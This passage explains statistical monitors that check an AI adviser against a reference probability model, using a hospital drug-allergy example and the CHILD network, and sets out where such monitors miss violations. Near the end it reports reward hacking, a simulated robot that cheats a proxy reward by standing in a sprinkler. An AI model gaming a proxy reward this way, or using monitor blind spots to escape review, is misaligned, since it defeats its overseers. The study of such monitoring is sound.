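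Any monitor with Laskey's guarantee involves a choice of rival, even if only implicitly. Ramdas and Wang explain that when the reference is a single model, every e-value is either a likelihood ratio against some rival or never larger than such a ratio. For example, a monitor that flags only allergic patients who receive drug A is equivalent to one that uses a rival in which every patient is allergic and receives A. The ratio is then 1,000 for the violation and 0 for everything else, so the cap is exact. This is the best possible rival for the hospital, which has only one prohibition, but it turns the monitor into a rule checker that needs no probabilities. A straw model is useful for problems that nobody has written down as a rule, and its success with them depends on how well its designer guessed the form they would take.

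### The AI system as the rival

A monitor with access to the AI system's distribution could use it instead of a straw model. The ratio S(x)/N(x) is then a Bayes factor between the two models, the number by which a case multiplies the odds of one against the other. The ratios for the hospital's three systems are given below, with the independent model for comparison.

| Rival | No allergy, drug A | No allergy, drug B | Allergy, drug A | Allergy, drug B |
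|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.90 | 1.20 | 60.1 | 0.40 |
| S1 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 0.80 |
| S3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that a software update has switched an adviser from N to S2. If an allergic patient then receives drug A, the ratio of 21 raises this to 17.5%. According to Polson and Zantedeschi, flagging minimizes the expected loss when the ratio exceeds the prior odds in favor of N, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a miss. If the odds are 99 to 1 and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9.9, so the ratio of 21 justifies a flag.

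The same measure is useless for S1. The violation has a ratio of 1, because S1 commits it as often as N does. The only cases with a ratio above 1 are patients without the allergy who receive drug B, which is acceptable. A monitor that flagged every ratio above 1 would interrupt the treatment of 40% of S1's patients and miss every violation. With S3, it would flag every allergic patient, including those who receive the right drug. The Bayes factor measures how much more typical a case is of the system than of the reference, but a case that is typical of both can still be unacceptable.

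There is still a strong theoretical argument for the ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies to detecting unfamiliar inputs, no other score that flags the same share of the reference's cases catches a larger share of the rival's. But even the best score can miss most of the rival's cases. A monitor that flags the ratio of 21 catches only 2.1% of S2's cases, because S2 treats nearly all patients as N would. The hospital would have to combine the ratios of many patients to tell S2 from N reliably.

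The ratio also requires S(x), which a monitor often lacks. A black-box system returns an answer without its probability. For language models, S(x) is calculated from the probabilities of tokens, the pieces of words from which the model builds its text. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that proprietary models in particular do not always provide these probabilities. A monitor can estimate S(x) from a log, but the estimates are least reliable for the rare violations.

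Even a system that reports the probability of its answer reports it only for a given input, while S(x) also includes how often that input occurs. The monitor can avoid needing that frequency by dividing S(output | input) by N(output | input). For an allergic patient who receives drug A, the ratio for S2 is still 21 (.21 divided by .01). The ratio for S3 is now 1 for every patient.

### Background models for unfamiliar inputs

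Researchers who want a program to recognize unfamiliar inputs can train a model on familiar data, but they lack a different part of the ratio, the distribution of the unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a model of the familiar data alone gives no information about the ratio. In one experiment, the paper fits a mixture of bell curves to a neural network's internal features of familiar images, then deliberately makes the fit worse. The model got better at detecting unfamiliar images as its fit to the familiar ones got worse.

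Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that flagging a low likelihood is equivalent to using a rival model under which all inputs are equally probable. In the hospital example, this rival gives each combination a probability of .25, and the ratio for a correctly treated allergic patient is 2.5 only because allergies are rare.

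A background model is a more realistic rival. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the version that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2019. One model learns the familiar data and another learns general background statistics, so the ratio of their likelihoods cancels what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common. This separated the two kinds of input much better than likelihood alone, but someone has to identify the background statistics and train a model on them. *The Signal in the Noise* makes the same objection and adds that a second model requires more computation. It also mentions a correction that needs less computation and is based on an image's complexity, measured for instance by the size of its compressed file. This correction can also be interpreted as a likelihood ratio.

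Zhang and colleagues avoided the extra training by using models that many organizations already have. Their rival was a large language model trained on general text, and their reference was the same model after further training on the familiar texts. They measured success by the probability that the score ranks a random unfamiliar text above a random familiar one, so .5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are some of their results for a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

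| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | .008 | 1.000 |
| Enron emails | Spam | .721 | .991 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | Requests of other kinds | .821 | .917 |
| Text messages | Spam | .960 | .866 |

In the first row, likelihood alone put the texts in the wrong order almost every time. Language models give short texts a higher likelihood than long ones regardless of topic, and the newsgroup posts were much longer than the review sentences. Length affects the likelihoods from both models, so its effect largely cancels out in the ratio.

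The ratio did worse than likelihood alone on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the deliberate misspellings spammers use to get past filters. A model of ordinary language also assigns these a low probability, so it is a poor rival for this kind of spam. When the researchers trained the rival on examples of spam, the result rose to 1.000. As with the two cancer models, success depended on whether the rival resembled the cases the monitor was supposed to catch.

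A classifier can also estimate the ratio without modeling either distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains one to distinguish familiar examples from unfamiliar ones at the level of individual pixels. If the training data contains equal numbers of both, the odds the classifier assigns to "unfamiliar" estimate the ratio. But training requires stand-ins for the unfamiliar examples, so someone still has to guess what those examples will be like.

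Zhang and colleagues also tested systems that answer questions, which is closer to monitoring an AI system's behavior. They tried to detect general-knowledge questions outside the field of a model specialized in law. The ratio for the question alone scored .25, much worse than guessing. They then had the model answer each question, and the ratio for the answer alone scored .91. For a model specialized in mathematics, the ratio scored .21 for the question and .64 for the answer. The ratio for the answer given the question scored .74 for the mathematics model but only .39 for the law model.

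## Conflict between an AI system's input and its output

When Zhang and colleagues tested question-answering systems, the results changed greatly depending on whether they scored the question, the answer, or the answer given the question. Anyone who uses data conflict to monitor an AI system faces a similar choice. Each case consists of an input, such as a patient's recorded findings, and the AI system's output. The system produces only the output, but Jensen's measure counts every conflict in the case, including conflicts between two findings in the input.

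### Removing the conflict within the input

For the monitoring arrangement that Onnes proposed, Onnes and colleagues want a measure that judges the system's behavior however unusual the patients are. They regard conflict within the input as noise and subtract it from the total. What remains is the input-output conflict, or IOconfl. For an input i made up of findings i₁, …, iₙ, an output o and a context c,

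IOconfl(o, i | c) = conf(o, i₁, …, iₙ) − conf(i₁, …, iₙ) = log₂ [ N(o | c) × N(i | c) / N(o, i | c) ]

Every probability comes from the reference model N in the given context. The product of the findings' separate probabilities appears in both conflicts, so it cancels. The result is the earlier formula for conflict between two groups of findings, with the whole input as one group and the output as the other.

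Suppose that two findings each have a probability of .5 under N but occur together in only 5% of patients. The output has a probability of .4 overall and .8 for patients with both findings. The probability of the whole case is .05 × .8, or .04, while the three separate probabilities multiply to .1. Jensen's measure is therefore log₂(.1/.04), or 1.32, and a monitor with a threshold of 0 flags the case. Subtracting the conflict between the two findings, which is log₂(.25/.05), or 2.32, leaves an IOconfl of −1. The findings make the system's answer twice as probable, so the flag would have drawn attention to an unusual patient rather than to bad advice.

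The subtraction can also reveal a conflict. If the same two findings occur together in 45% of patients, they support each other and their conflict is −0.85. If they also lower the output's probability from 0.4 to 0.25, IOconfl is 0.68, but Jensen's measure for the whole case is −0.17. The agreement between the findings hides their conflict with the output, just as the agreement of many sensors hid the faults in the oil production facility.

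Conflict within the input is noise when judging the system, but it can reveal errors in the data. The wrong amplitude in the MUNIN trial was an input value, so IOconfl would have excluded its conflict with the other findings. The system may not be at fault when its diagnosis fits a mistyped measurement, but a doctor should still correct the measurement before treating the patient. A program that computes IOconfl by subtraction also has the input conflict, so it can report a high input conflict to the people who enter the data and a high IOconfl to those who review the advice.

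### Before and after the input

Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by N(i | c) gives a simpler form:

IOconfl(o, i | c) = log₂ [ N(o | c) / N(o | i, c) ]

IOconfl compares the output's probability before and after the monitor takes the input into account. A value of 1 means that the input halves the probability, and −1 means that it doubles it. Information theorists call the same quantity with the opposite sign pointwise mutual information. The average of pointwise mutual information over cases drawn from N is the mutual information between input and output, which is never negative, so IOconfl averages 0 or less over those cases.

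IOconfl is also a likelihood ratio, comparing N with a system that returns each output as often as N does but independently of the input. Laskey's 2^−K limit on high scores therefore applies to IOconfl.

The formula does not include the AI system's distribution S. The system supplies the case and all the probabilities come from N, so the monitor tests cases against N and does not compare two distributions.

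### Zero as a threshold

Jensen's threshold of 0 is a natural choice for IOconfl too, since IOconfl is 0 when input and output are independent. Onnes and colleagues leave open whether a value above 0 is reason enough to raise a flag, because it indicates only that the input has made the output less probable.

A diagnosis that the monitor flags often isn't wrong. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and a finding lowers one patient's probability of having it to 60%. The disease is still the best diagnosis under N, but its IOconfl is log₂(.8/.6), or 0.42, so the monitor flags it.

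The threshold can also miss outputs that are wrong for every patient. Suppose the hospital runs short of drug A and reserves it for emergencies, so N gives A a probability of .01 for every patient in this context. An adviser that still recommends A scores log₂(.01/.01) = 0, and the monitor lets every recommendation pass. The score is 0 because the context has already lowered the probability of A and the input does not lower it further. The same would happen with the cancer drugs that China had not yet approved, if the reference gave them the same tiny probability for every patient. This gap is serious because local rules that hold for all patients are among the main reasons for including the context.

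A monitor could close the gap by treating the context as part of the input and comparing N(o | i, c) with N(o) instead of N(o | c). If shortages are rare, the probability of A before anyone knows about the shortage stays close to .601, and the score is about 5.9. Onnes and colleagues instead kept the measure and changed the threshold.

### A threshold that depends on the output

Their derivation assumes that the AI system always returns its most probable output. If there are r possible outputs, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/r under S, because r probabilities that are all below 1/r would add up to less than 1.

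Onnes and colleagues first consider a monitor that has no information about the context and whose reference agrees with the system. N(o | i) then equals S(o | i) and lies between 1/r and 1, so the ratio inside the logarithm, N(o) / N(o | i), lies between N(o) and r × N(o). They assume that the system is good at its general task, and the reference adds nothing to it here, so they want the monitor to raise no flags. The threshold must therefore be at least log₂(r × N(o)).

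Once the monitor knows the context, N may disagree with the system, and N(o | i, c) can fall below 1/r. Some other output must then be more probable under N for this input and context. Onnes and colleagues take this as a reason to question the output, and they propose a flag whenever

IOconfl(o, i | c) > log₂ [ r × N(o | c) ]

The threshold is called dynamic because it varies with the output and the context. It corrects both errors of the fixed threshold. For the disease that 80% of patients have, with "present" and "absent" as the only outputs, the threshold is log₂(1.6), or 0.68, and the score of 0.42 is below it. For drug A during the shortage, the threshold is log₂(.02), or −5.64, and the score of 0 is far above it.

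The monitor can let an output pass even when N gives another output a much higher probability. With six possible outputs, one with a probability of .2 passes when another has .8, because .2 is more than 1/6. An output is certain to be the most probable one only if its probability is above one half. Between 1/r and one half, it may or may not be the most probable, and Onnes and colleagues chose to let all such outputs pass. With two possible outputs, 1/r is one half, so this middle range disappears and the monitor flags the less probable output.

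A flag may not reflect a rule of the local context. Onnes and colleagues acknowledge that S and N may differ in how they model the general task, and that the monitor cannot check this because S is unknown. They add in a footnote that a normative model may not be designed to predict the output. This matters because the derivation treats a low probability as a sign that the output is unacceptable, even where N's probabilities express no rule.

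### The prior cancels

Without the logarithms, the dynamic rule is

N(o | c) / N(o | i, c) > r × N(o | c)

The output's prior probability, N(o | c), stands on both sides. Dividing it out and rearranging gives

N(o | i, c) < 1/r

The monitor flags an output exactly when its probability, given the input and the context, is below 1/r. Onnes and colleagues mention this condition in the derivation but present the result as IOconfl with a threshold that depends on the prior. Although the score and the threshold both depend on the prior, the decision does not, so a program can look up one conditional probability and skip the conflict measure.

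The rule uses a rival model that picks all outputs equally often, instead of one that picks them in their usual proportions. It also raises an alarm when a probability is low, but it works better than a fixed limit on the probability of the whole case. A rare combination of findings does not trigger it, because the probability is conditional on the findings.

The monitor's results still depend heavily on how finely N divides the outputs. If N lists a hundred equally common brands of drug B, there are 101 possible outputs and the cut-off drops from .5 to .009901. Drug A for an allergic patient has a probability of .01 and passes. Each brand of B has a probability of .009900 for an allergic patient and even less for other patients, so the monitor flags every prescription of B and none of A. IOconfl with a threshold of 0 avoids this problem because splitting B into brands divides its probability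 by a hundred both before and after the input, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

A cut-off of 1/r can also produce many flags when a system follows N perfectly by varying its outputs in N's proportions. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, presented the CHILD network and printed its probabilities after a single finding, a report of left ventricular hypertrophy (thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber). This report raises the probability of PAIVS, a disease in which the passage from the heart to the lungs is blocked, from 22% to 64%, giving that diagnosis an IOconfl of −1.54. The other five diseases have probabilities of 16%, 14%, 2%, 2% and 2%. The cut-off for six diseases is 16.7%, so the monitor would flag all five, which together account for 36% of babies with this report. In the worst case, one output has a probability slightly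 above 1/r and all the others are slightly below it. With six outputs, the monitor would then flag nearly five sixths of cases drawn from N.

The disease at 16% would have passed at 17%. Few expert estimates are accurate to one percentage point, and CHILD contains 230 numbers its builders obtained from experts. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), a reissue of a study that preceded CHILD, reports that three heart specialists at the same hospital gave extremely good estimates of the frequency of findings in newborns with hypoplastic left heart, a severe underdevelopment of the heart's left side. For non-urgent heart disease, however, their idea of the main problem was far from what referring doctors reported over the telephone. With a sharp cut-off, such errors would cause a monitor to raise or miss flags without any change in the AI system.

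### The experiment with CHILD

Onnes and colleagues compared three rules on CHILD: Jensen's measure with a threshold of 0, IOconfl with a threshold of 0, and IOconfl with the dynamic threshold. Four reported findings have 40 possible combinations of values. For each combination, the simulated AI system, which was CHILD with the context summed out, gave its most probable diagnosis. The researchers scored each of the 40 pairs of findings and diagnosis in six contexts, which combined three age groups with the presence or absence of birth asphyxia. All three rules used N in the given context.

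Of the 240 cases, Jensen's measure flagged 28, IOconfl with a threshold of 0 flagged 12, and IOconfl with the dynamic threshold flagged 5. The flagged cases came from 13 of the 40 inputs. The table groups the inputs by which of the two IOconfl rules flagged them.

| Inputs | Jensen's measure, threshold 0 | IOconfl, threshold 0 | IOconfl, dynamic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 flagged by neither IOconfl rule | 17 | 0 | 0 |
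| 3 flagged only with threshold 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 flagged with both thresholds | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 flagged only with the dynamic threshold | 8 | 0 | 2 |

For seven of the inputs, IOconfl was not above 0 in any context, yet Jensen's measure flagged them 25 times. Those flags can only come from conflict among the four findings, so they had nothing to do with the diagnosis. The subtraction removed them, and they were nearly all of the original measure's flags. With the same threshold, IOconfl also added five flags on three inputs that Jensen's measure never flagged. The findings in those inputs supported each other so strongly that Jensen's measure missed their conflict with the diagnosis.

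Moving from the fixed to the dynamic threshold removed nine flags, all for diagnoses that the findings had made less probable but that still had a probability of at least one sixth. It also added two flags for diagnoses whose probability was below one sixth, although the findings had not lowered it. One of these is the Fallot diagnosis mentioned earlier, for a baby with no grunting, a patchy X-ray and no report of left ventricular hypertrophy. Jensen's measure flagged this diagnosis in all six contexts. IOconfl flagged it in none of them with the fixed threshold of 0, and only for the youngest babies with birth asphyxia with the dynamic threshold.

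Onnes and colleagues conclude that the dynamic threshold succeeds in flagging inputs in specific contexts, and each of its five flags occurred in only one context. Their set-up guarantees part of this result. The simulated system's probability for a diagnosis is an average of N's probabilities in the six contexts, weighted by how likely each context is given the findings. This average is at least one sixth for the diagnosis that the system returns, so N's probability for that diagnosis cannot be below one sixth in every context. The dynamic rule could therefore never have flagged an input in all six contexts, whereas Jensen's measure did so twice.

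The counts are also a poor guide to how often a hospital would see a flag, because the experiment gave all 240 cases equal weight. Half of the cases involve birth asphyxia, but only 10% of babies have it according to the CHILD probabilities in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025).

The greater difficulty is that CHILD contains no norms. Its builders wanted a diagnostic aid, and its probabilities describe how diseases occur and present. A flag means that a diagnosis is improbable in its context, not that it violates a norm. Onnes and colleagues rightly decline to rank the three rules, because they have no ground truth about which diagnoses were unacceptable. Records of real patients could settle part of the question. Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention data on nearly 600 babies at the hospital. With final diagnoses for such a group, researchers could check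 whether the diagnoses a rule flags are wrong more often than the rest. A test of norms would need experts who could identify violations and a network built from a protocol. Renooij's *Publications*, a list that extends into 2026, includes no later paper devoted to testing IOconfl. The two later papers with Onnes are about building Bayesian networks.

### The hospital's four cases

In the hospital example, the only input variable is the allergy record. A single variable has no internal conflict, so IOconfl equals the data conflict calculated earlier. With two possible outputs, the dynamic rule flags a drug whose probability for the patient is below one half.

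| Case | IOconfl | Dynamic threshold | Probability of the drug for this patient | Flag with either threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy, drug A | −0.15 | 0.27 | .67 | no |
| No allergy, drug B | 0.26 | −0.33 | .33 | yes |
| Allergy, drug A | 5.91 | 0.27 | .01 | yes |
| Allergy, drug B | −1.31 | −0.33 | .99 | no |

Both thresholds flag the violation, but they also flag drug B for patients without the allergy, which the protocol allows. In that case, the conflict exceeds the dynamic threshold by more than it exceeds the other, because the dynamic threshold is lower for the less common drug.

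The consequences for the three advisers, and for one that follows N, are the same with either threshold.

| Adviser | Flags per 1,000 patients | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| N | 301 | 1 |
| S1 | 401 | 1 |
| S2 | 321 | 21 |
| S3 | 236 | 3 |

S1 produces the most flags, although it is no worse than the reference by the protocol's standards. S2 gives the wrong drug to 21 allergic patients but produces only 7% more flags than an adviser that follows N. A reviewer who read all 321 of S2's flags would find the violations, but one who only counted flags would investigate S1.

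These advisers vary their advice in the proportions given by S, so they do not meet the assumption behind the dynamic threshold. If each always returned its most probable drug, the violations and the flags would disappear. That result is reassuring only if the adviser's most probable drug is also the most probable under N. If an adviser gave B a slightly higher probability than the alternative for patients without the allergy, the monitor would flag every such patient, although none of the prescriptions would break the protocol.

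### Capping the false alarms

A hospital can also set the threshold by choosing how many false alarms it will accept. If it wants flags on at most 1% of the cases that N produces, it can use any of the thresholds between 0.26 and 5.91 that single out the violation. Every flag then marks a violation, and the number of flags per thousand patients is one for the adviser that follows N (instead of 301), one for S1, 21 for S2 and three for S3.

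The monitor needs a separate threshold of this kind for each context, because the context changes both the scores and how often they occur.

A cap of this kind applies to the average over the patients that N expects. If the hospital set it at 0.2%, it would still allow the violation, since N produces one in every thousand cases. But if the share of allergic patients rose from 10% to 30%, as it does among S3's patients, an adviser that prescribed exactly as N does would be flagged in 0.3% of cases.

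Applying the cap separately to each input avoids this. For a given patient, a program adds up the probabilities of all outputs that are no more probable than the one the system returned, and it flags the output if the sum is within the cap. This is Habbema's surprise index, restricted to the output. The program needs to go through only the r possible outputs, so the objection that it would have to compare too many combinations does not apply.

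With a cap of 5%, the monitor flags drug A for an allergic patient, where the sum is 1%, but not drug B for a patient without the allergy, where the sum is 33%. During the shortage, it flags A for every patient. It never flags N's most probable output, because the sum for that output is always 100%. The method thus keeps the main advantage of the dynamic threshold and produces far fewer false alarms. After the report of left ventricular hypertrophy, for example, a cap of 10% would flag only the three diseases at 2% each, which together make up 6% of cases, instead of five diseases that make up 36%.

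The monitor still fails when drug B comes in a hundred brands, because drug A, at .01, becomes the single most probable output for an allergic patient and the monitor doesn't flag it. Sorting each patient's possible outputs by IOconfl instead of by probability solves this, because A still scores 5.91 for an allergic patient and every brand of B scores −1.31. But the monitor then again fails to flag A in the shortage, where A and B both score 0 and no cap below 100% allows a flag. IOconfl is therefore better for a rule that depends on the patient, such as an allergy, and the plain conditional probability is better for a ban that applies to everyone.

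A cap on false alarms does not guarantee that violations will be flagged. With a separate cap for each input, any cap below 1% would prevent flagging any prescription of A to an allergic patient, because N gives that prescription a probability of .01. If the builders of N had entered .06 as a precaution, a cap of 5% would also prevent the flag. A probability of 0 would make the score infinite and allow a flag under any cap, but this works only for combinations that somebody had already thought to forbid.

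## Average differences between two whole distributions

To compare advisers, a monitor needs a distribution-level measure. Such a measure compares S(x) with N(x) for every possible case x and combines the differences into one number. A case-level score such as IOconfl cannot show that S2 gives drug A to allergic patients more often than S1 does.

Statisticians have many ways to measure the difference between two distributions. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten of them and shows that the choice can strongly affect how fast, and in what sense, one distribution approaches another. The calculations below assume full knowledge of S, which a monitor can usually only estimate.

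### Relative entropy and its two directions

When the AI system served as the rival model, each case had the score log₂[S(x)/N(x)]. Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of this score over the cases that the system produces:

KL(S‖N) = Σ S(x) × log₂ [ S(x) / N(x) ]

KL divergence is a sum over all cases, measured in bits. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as a way to detect drift between training data and the data a system receives in use. The catalogue interprets the value as the expected excess surprise from using N as a model when the cases come from S.

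For S2, only the two combinations with an allergy contribute. The violation adds .021 × 4.39, or .0922, and the correct treatment adds .079 × −0.33, or −.0257, for a total of .0665 bits. S1 differs from N only for patients without the allergy, and its total is .0345 bits. By this measure, S2 is about twice as far from the reference as S1.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity, the average of log₂[N(x)/S(x)] over the cases the reference would produce. KL(N‖S) is .0333 bits for S1 and .0278 for S2, so S1 now looks worse. The violation still has a ratio of 21, but its weight in the average is .001 instead of .021.

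KL(S‖N) is large when the system often does things that are very improbable under the reference, and KL(N‖S) is large when the system seldom does things that are probable under the reference. Neither measures harm. The harmless adviser that gives drug B to everyone has a KL(S‖N) of 1.43 bits, more than twenty times that of S2. Its KL(N‖S) is infinite because 60% of the reference's cases are patients without the allergy who receive A, and this adviser never gives A.

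*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book on training language models, uses the name "reverse KL" for the direction that averages over the trained system's own outputs, which corresponds to KL(S‖N). In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) give a reason to prefer this direction when a distribution changes over time, because people would rather ask how likely the new data are under the old model than the reverse. This reason applies well to a monitor, because its data come from the system and its model is the reference. The other direction is more useful for detecting omissions, such as when an adviser stops ordering a test the protocol requires.

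### Total variation, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(S, N) = ½ Σ |S(x) − N(x)|

*Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) describes total variation distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to a single event. For S1, that event is drug B for a patient without the allergy, which has a probability of .40 instead of .30, so the distance is .10. For S2, it is the violation, which has a probability of .021 instead of .001, so the distance is .02. Total variation distance is also the smallest share of cases that must change to turn one distribution into the other, which is 100 patients in a thousand for S1 and 20 for S2.

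Squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H²(S, N) = ½ Σ ( √S(x) − √N(x) )²

Gibbs and Su leave out the ½, so their version has a maximum of 2 instead of 1. Taking square roots magnifies differences between small probabilities. The gap between .50 and .60 shrinks from .10 to .067, while the gap between .001 and .021 grows from .02 to .113. S1 scores .0059 and S2 scores .0070.

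Jensen–Shannon divergence uses relative entropy but compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(S, N) = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(N‖M), where M(x) = ½ [ S(x) + N(x) ]

M(x) is always at least half of S(x) and half of N(x), so no ratio exceeds 2, no logarithm exceeds 1, and the result lies between 0 and 1 bit. According to *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018), it reaches 1 bit only when the two distributions have no case in common. S1 and S2 score almost the same, at .0085 and .0089 bits.

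Chi-squared divergence squares each difference and divides by the reference probability:

χ²(S‖N) = Σ [ S(x) − N(x) ]² / N(x)

For S1 this gives .01/.60 + .01/.30, or .05. For S2 the violation contributes .0004/.001, or .40, and the other term is negligible. Like relative entropy, chi-squared has two directions. Dividing by S(x) instead of N(x) gives .045 for S1 and .024 for S2, so S1 now scores higher than S2.

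The table gives the formal properties of these measures. The last two columns show what a case adds to the total if one distribution gives it a probability of 0 and the other does not.

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Metric | N(x) = 0, S(x) > 0 | S(x) = 0, N(x) > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(S‖N) | 0 to ∞ | no | no | ∞ | 0 |
| KL(N‖S) | 0 to ∞ | no | no | 0 | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to 1 | yes | its square root is | ½ S(x) | ½ N(x) |
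| Squared Hellinger | 0 to 1 | yes | its square root is | ½ S(x) | ½ N(x) |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | ½ S(x) | ½ N(x) |
| χ²(S‖N) | 0 to ∞ | no | no | ∞ | N(x) |

A metric is symmetric, is 0 only for identical distributions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If a system changes in steps, the sum of a metric's distances between successive versions can therefore overstate the total change but never understate it. Relative entropy is not a metric, and its sum can understate the change. Suppose one software update raises an adviser's violations from 0.1% to 1% of cases and the next raises them to 10%. If the monitor distinguishes only violations from other cases, the relative entropy of each version from the one before is .020 and then .208 bits, .229 in total,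 but the relative entropy of the latest version from the original is .529 bits. Adding up the changes from each update would miss more than half of the drift. Total variation distance, which is a metric, is .009 for the first update and .09 for the second, and these add up to the direct distance of .099.

Four combinations are easy to add up by hand, but exact calculation is intractable in general for large Bayesian networks. Kwisthout and van der Gaag (2012) note this for relative entropy in *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning*, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues note it for total variation.

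### Why the measures rank S1 and S2 differently

Each of these measures multiplies N(x) by a penalty that depends only on the ratio r = S(x)/N(x), then adds up the results. Measures of this form are called f-divergences. The penalty is |r − 1|/2 for total variation, (√r − 1)²/2 for squared Hellinger distance and (r − 1)² for chi-squared. For KL(S‖N) it is r log₂ r, which is negative when r is below 1. Subtracting about 1.44 × (r − 1) makes this penalty positive for every ratio except 1 and leaves the total unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1 under both distributions. A similar adjustment works for KL(N‖S).

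S1 departs from N mainly on drug B for patients without the allergy, where the ratio is 4/3 and the probability under N is .30. S2 departs mainly on the violation, where the ratio is 21 and the probability under N is .001. The first probability is 300 times the second, so the violation contributes more only if its penalty is more than 300 times as large. The last column of the next table gives the penalty for a ratio of 21 divided by the penalty for 4/3.

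| Measure | S1 | S2 | S2 ÷ S1 | Penalty for 21 ÷ penalty for 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | .10 | .02 | 0.20 | 60 |
| KL(N‖S) | .0333 | .0278 | 0.84 | 371 |
| Jensen–Shannon | .0085 | .0089 | 1.05 | 468 |
| Squared Hellinger | .0059 | .0070 | 1.19 | 536 |
| KL(S‖N) | .0345 | .0665 | 1.93 | 874 |
| χ²(S‖N) | .05 | .40 | 8.08 | 3,600 |

Total variation is the only measure whose penalty is proportional to the ratio's distance from 1. A ratio of 21 is 60 times as far from 1 as 4/3 is, and 60 is well below 300. Under the other measures, halving a small departure from 1 cuts the penalty to about a quarter, so they give little weight to S1's modest change in how often two common treatments occur. Chi-squared also penalizes large ratios most heavily, which is why it puts S2 so far ahead.

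For KL(N‖S), S2's violation contributes .0245 bits, more than the .0198 from S1's extra prescriptions of drug B. S1 still has the higher total because it also gives drug A to fewer patients without the allergy, which adds .0136 bits. S2 also treats fewer allergic patients correctly, but this adds only .0034 bits.

A hospital that cares about violations will agree with the measures that put S2 first, but only because violations are rare under N. These measures would give the same penalty to an equally rare but harmless treatment.

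The difference between KL and chi-squared also matters when training AI systems. Developers often train a system to maximize a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and the system may find behavior that scores well on the proxy but is bad by the true standard. To discourage this, they can subtract from the score a penalty for diverging from a base system whose behavior is known to be reasonable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that when the trained system does something improbable under the base system, the KL penalty grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the two systems' probabilities, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with that logarithm, so chi-squared should do more to prevent extreme departures.

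The experiments compared the median true rewards of systems trained with each penalty, using five training runs in each of five environments. For a language model, training without a penalty lowered the reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty to 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs with KL. Chi-squared had a clearer advantage for a simulated robot that waters tomatoes and can cheat by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered. When the penalty applied to both the situations it reached and the actions it took, the robot earned 9.17 with chi-squared and 6.86 with KL. In a simulation of pandemic policy, however, a KL penalty gave the best result. The experiments support using chi-squared to guard against extreme behavior, but it was not the best choice in every environment.

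### Prohibitions with probability zero

Suppose the hospital's modellers want N to express the protocol strictly, so they lower the probability of the violation to 0 and raise that of the correct treatment of allergic patients from .099 to .10. KL(S‖N) and χ²(S‖N) are then infinite for all three advisers, because each sometimes gives A to an allergic patient. Both measures would be infinite even for an adviser that did so once in a million cases.

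This result is correct in a narrow sense, since a single violation proves that the cases do not come from N. But a monitor that uses the measure this way only checks whether a rule was broken and can no longer distinguish S2 from S1.

KL(N‖S) stays finite, at .0348 bits for S1 and .0340 for S2. It contains no term for the violations, so they affect it only by taking probability from the correct treatments. The bounded measures also stay finite but hardly distinguish a forbidden act from a rare one. Making the prohibition strict raises S2's Jensen–Shannon divergence from .0089 to .0114 and its total variation distance from .020 to .021.

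The usual remedy for infinite values is smoothing, which replaces each 0 with a small positive number. The resulting value of KL(S‖N) depends heavily on the number chosen.

| Probability of the violation under N | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .001 | .034 | .067 | .222 |
| One in a million | .043 | .275 | .247 |
| One in a billion | .053 | .484 | .277 |

Each time the modellers divide the probability that N gives to violations by ten, KL(S‖N) rises by 3.32 bits multiplied by the adviser's frequency of violations, which is .07 for S2 and .003 for S1. S3 is by far the worst of the three advisers when that probability is .001, but S2 is the worst when it is one in a million, even though the advisers have not changed. The modellers cannot use data to find the right value, because the protocol does not permit violations at any rate. S2's total variation distance stays at about .02 throughout.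 *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) states the general result that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily high relative entropy.

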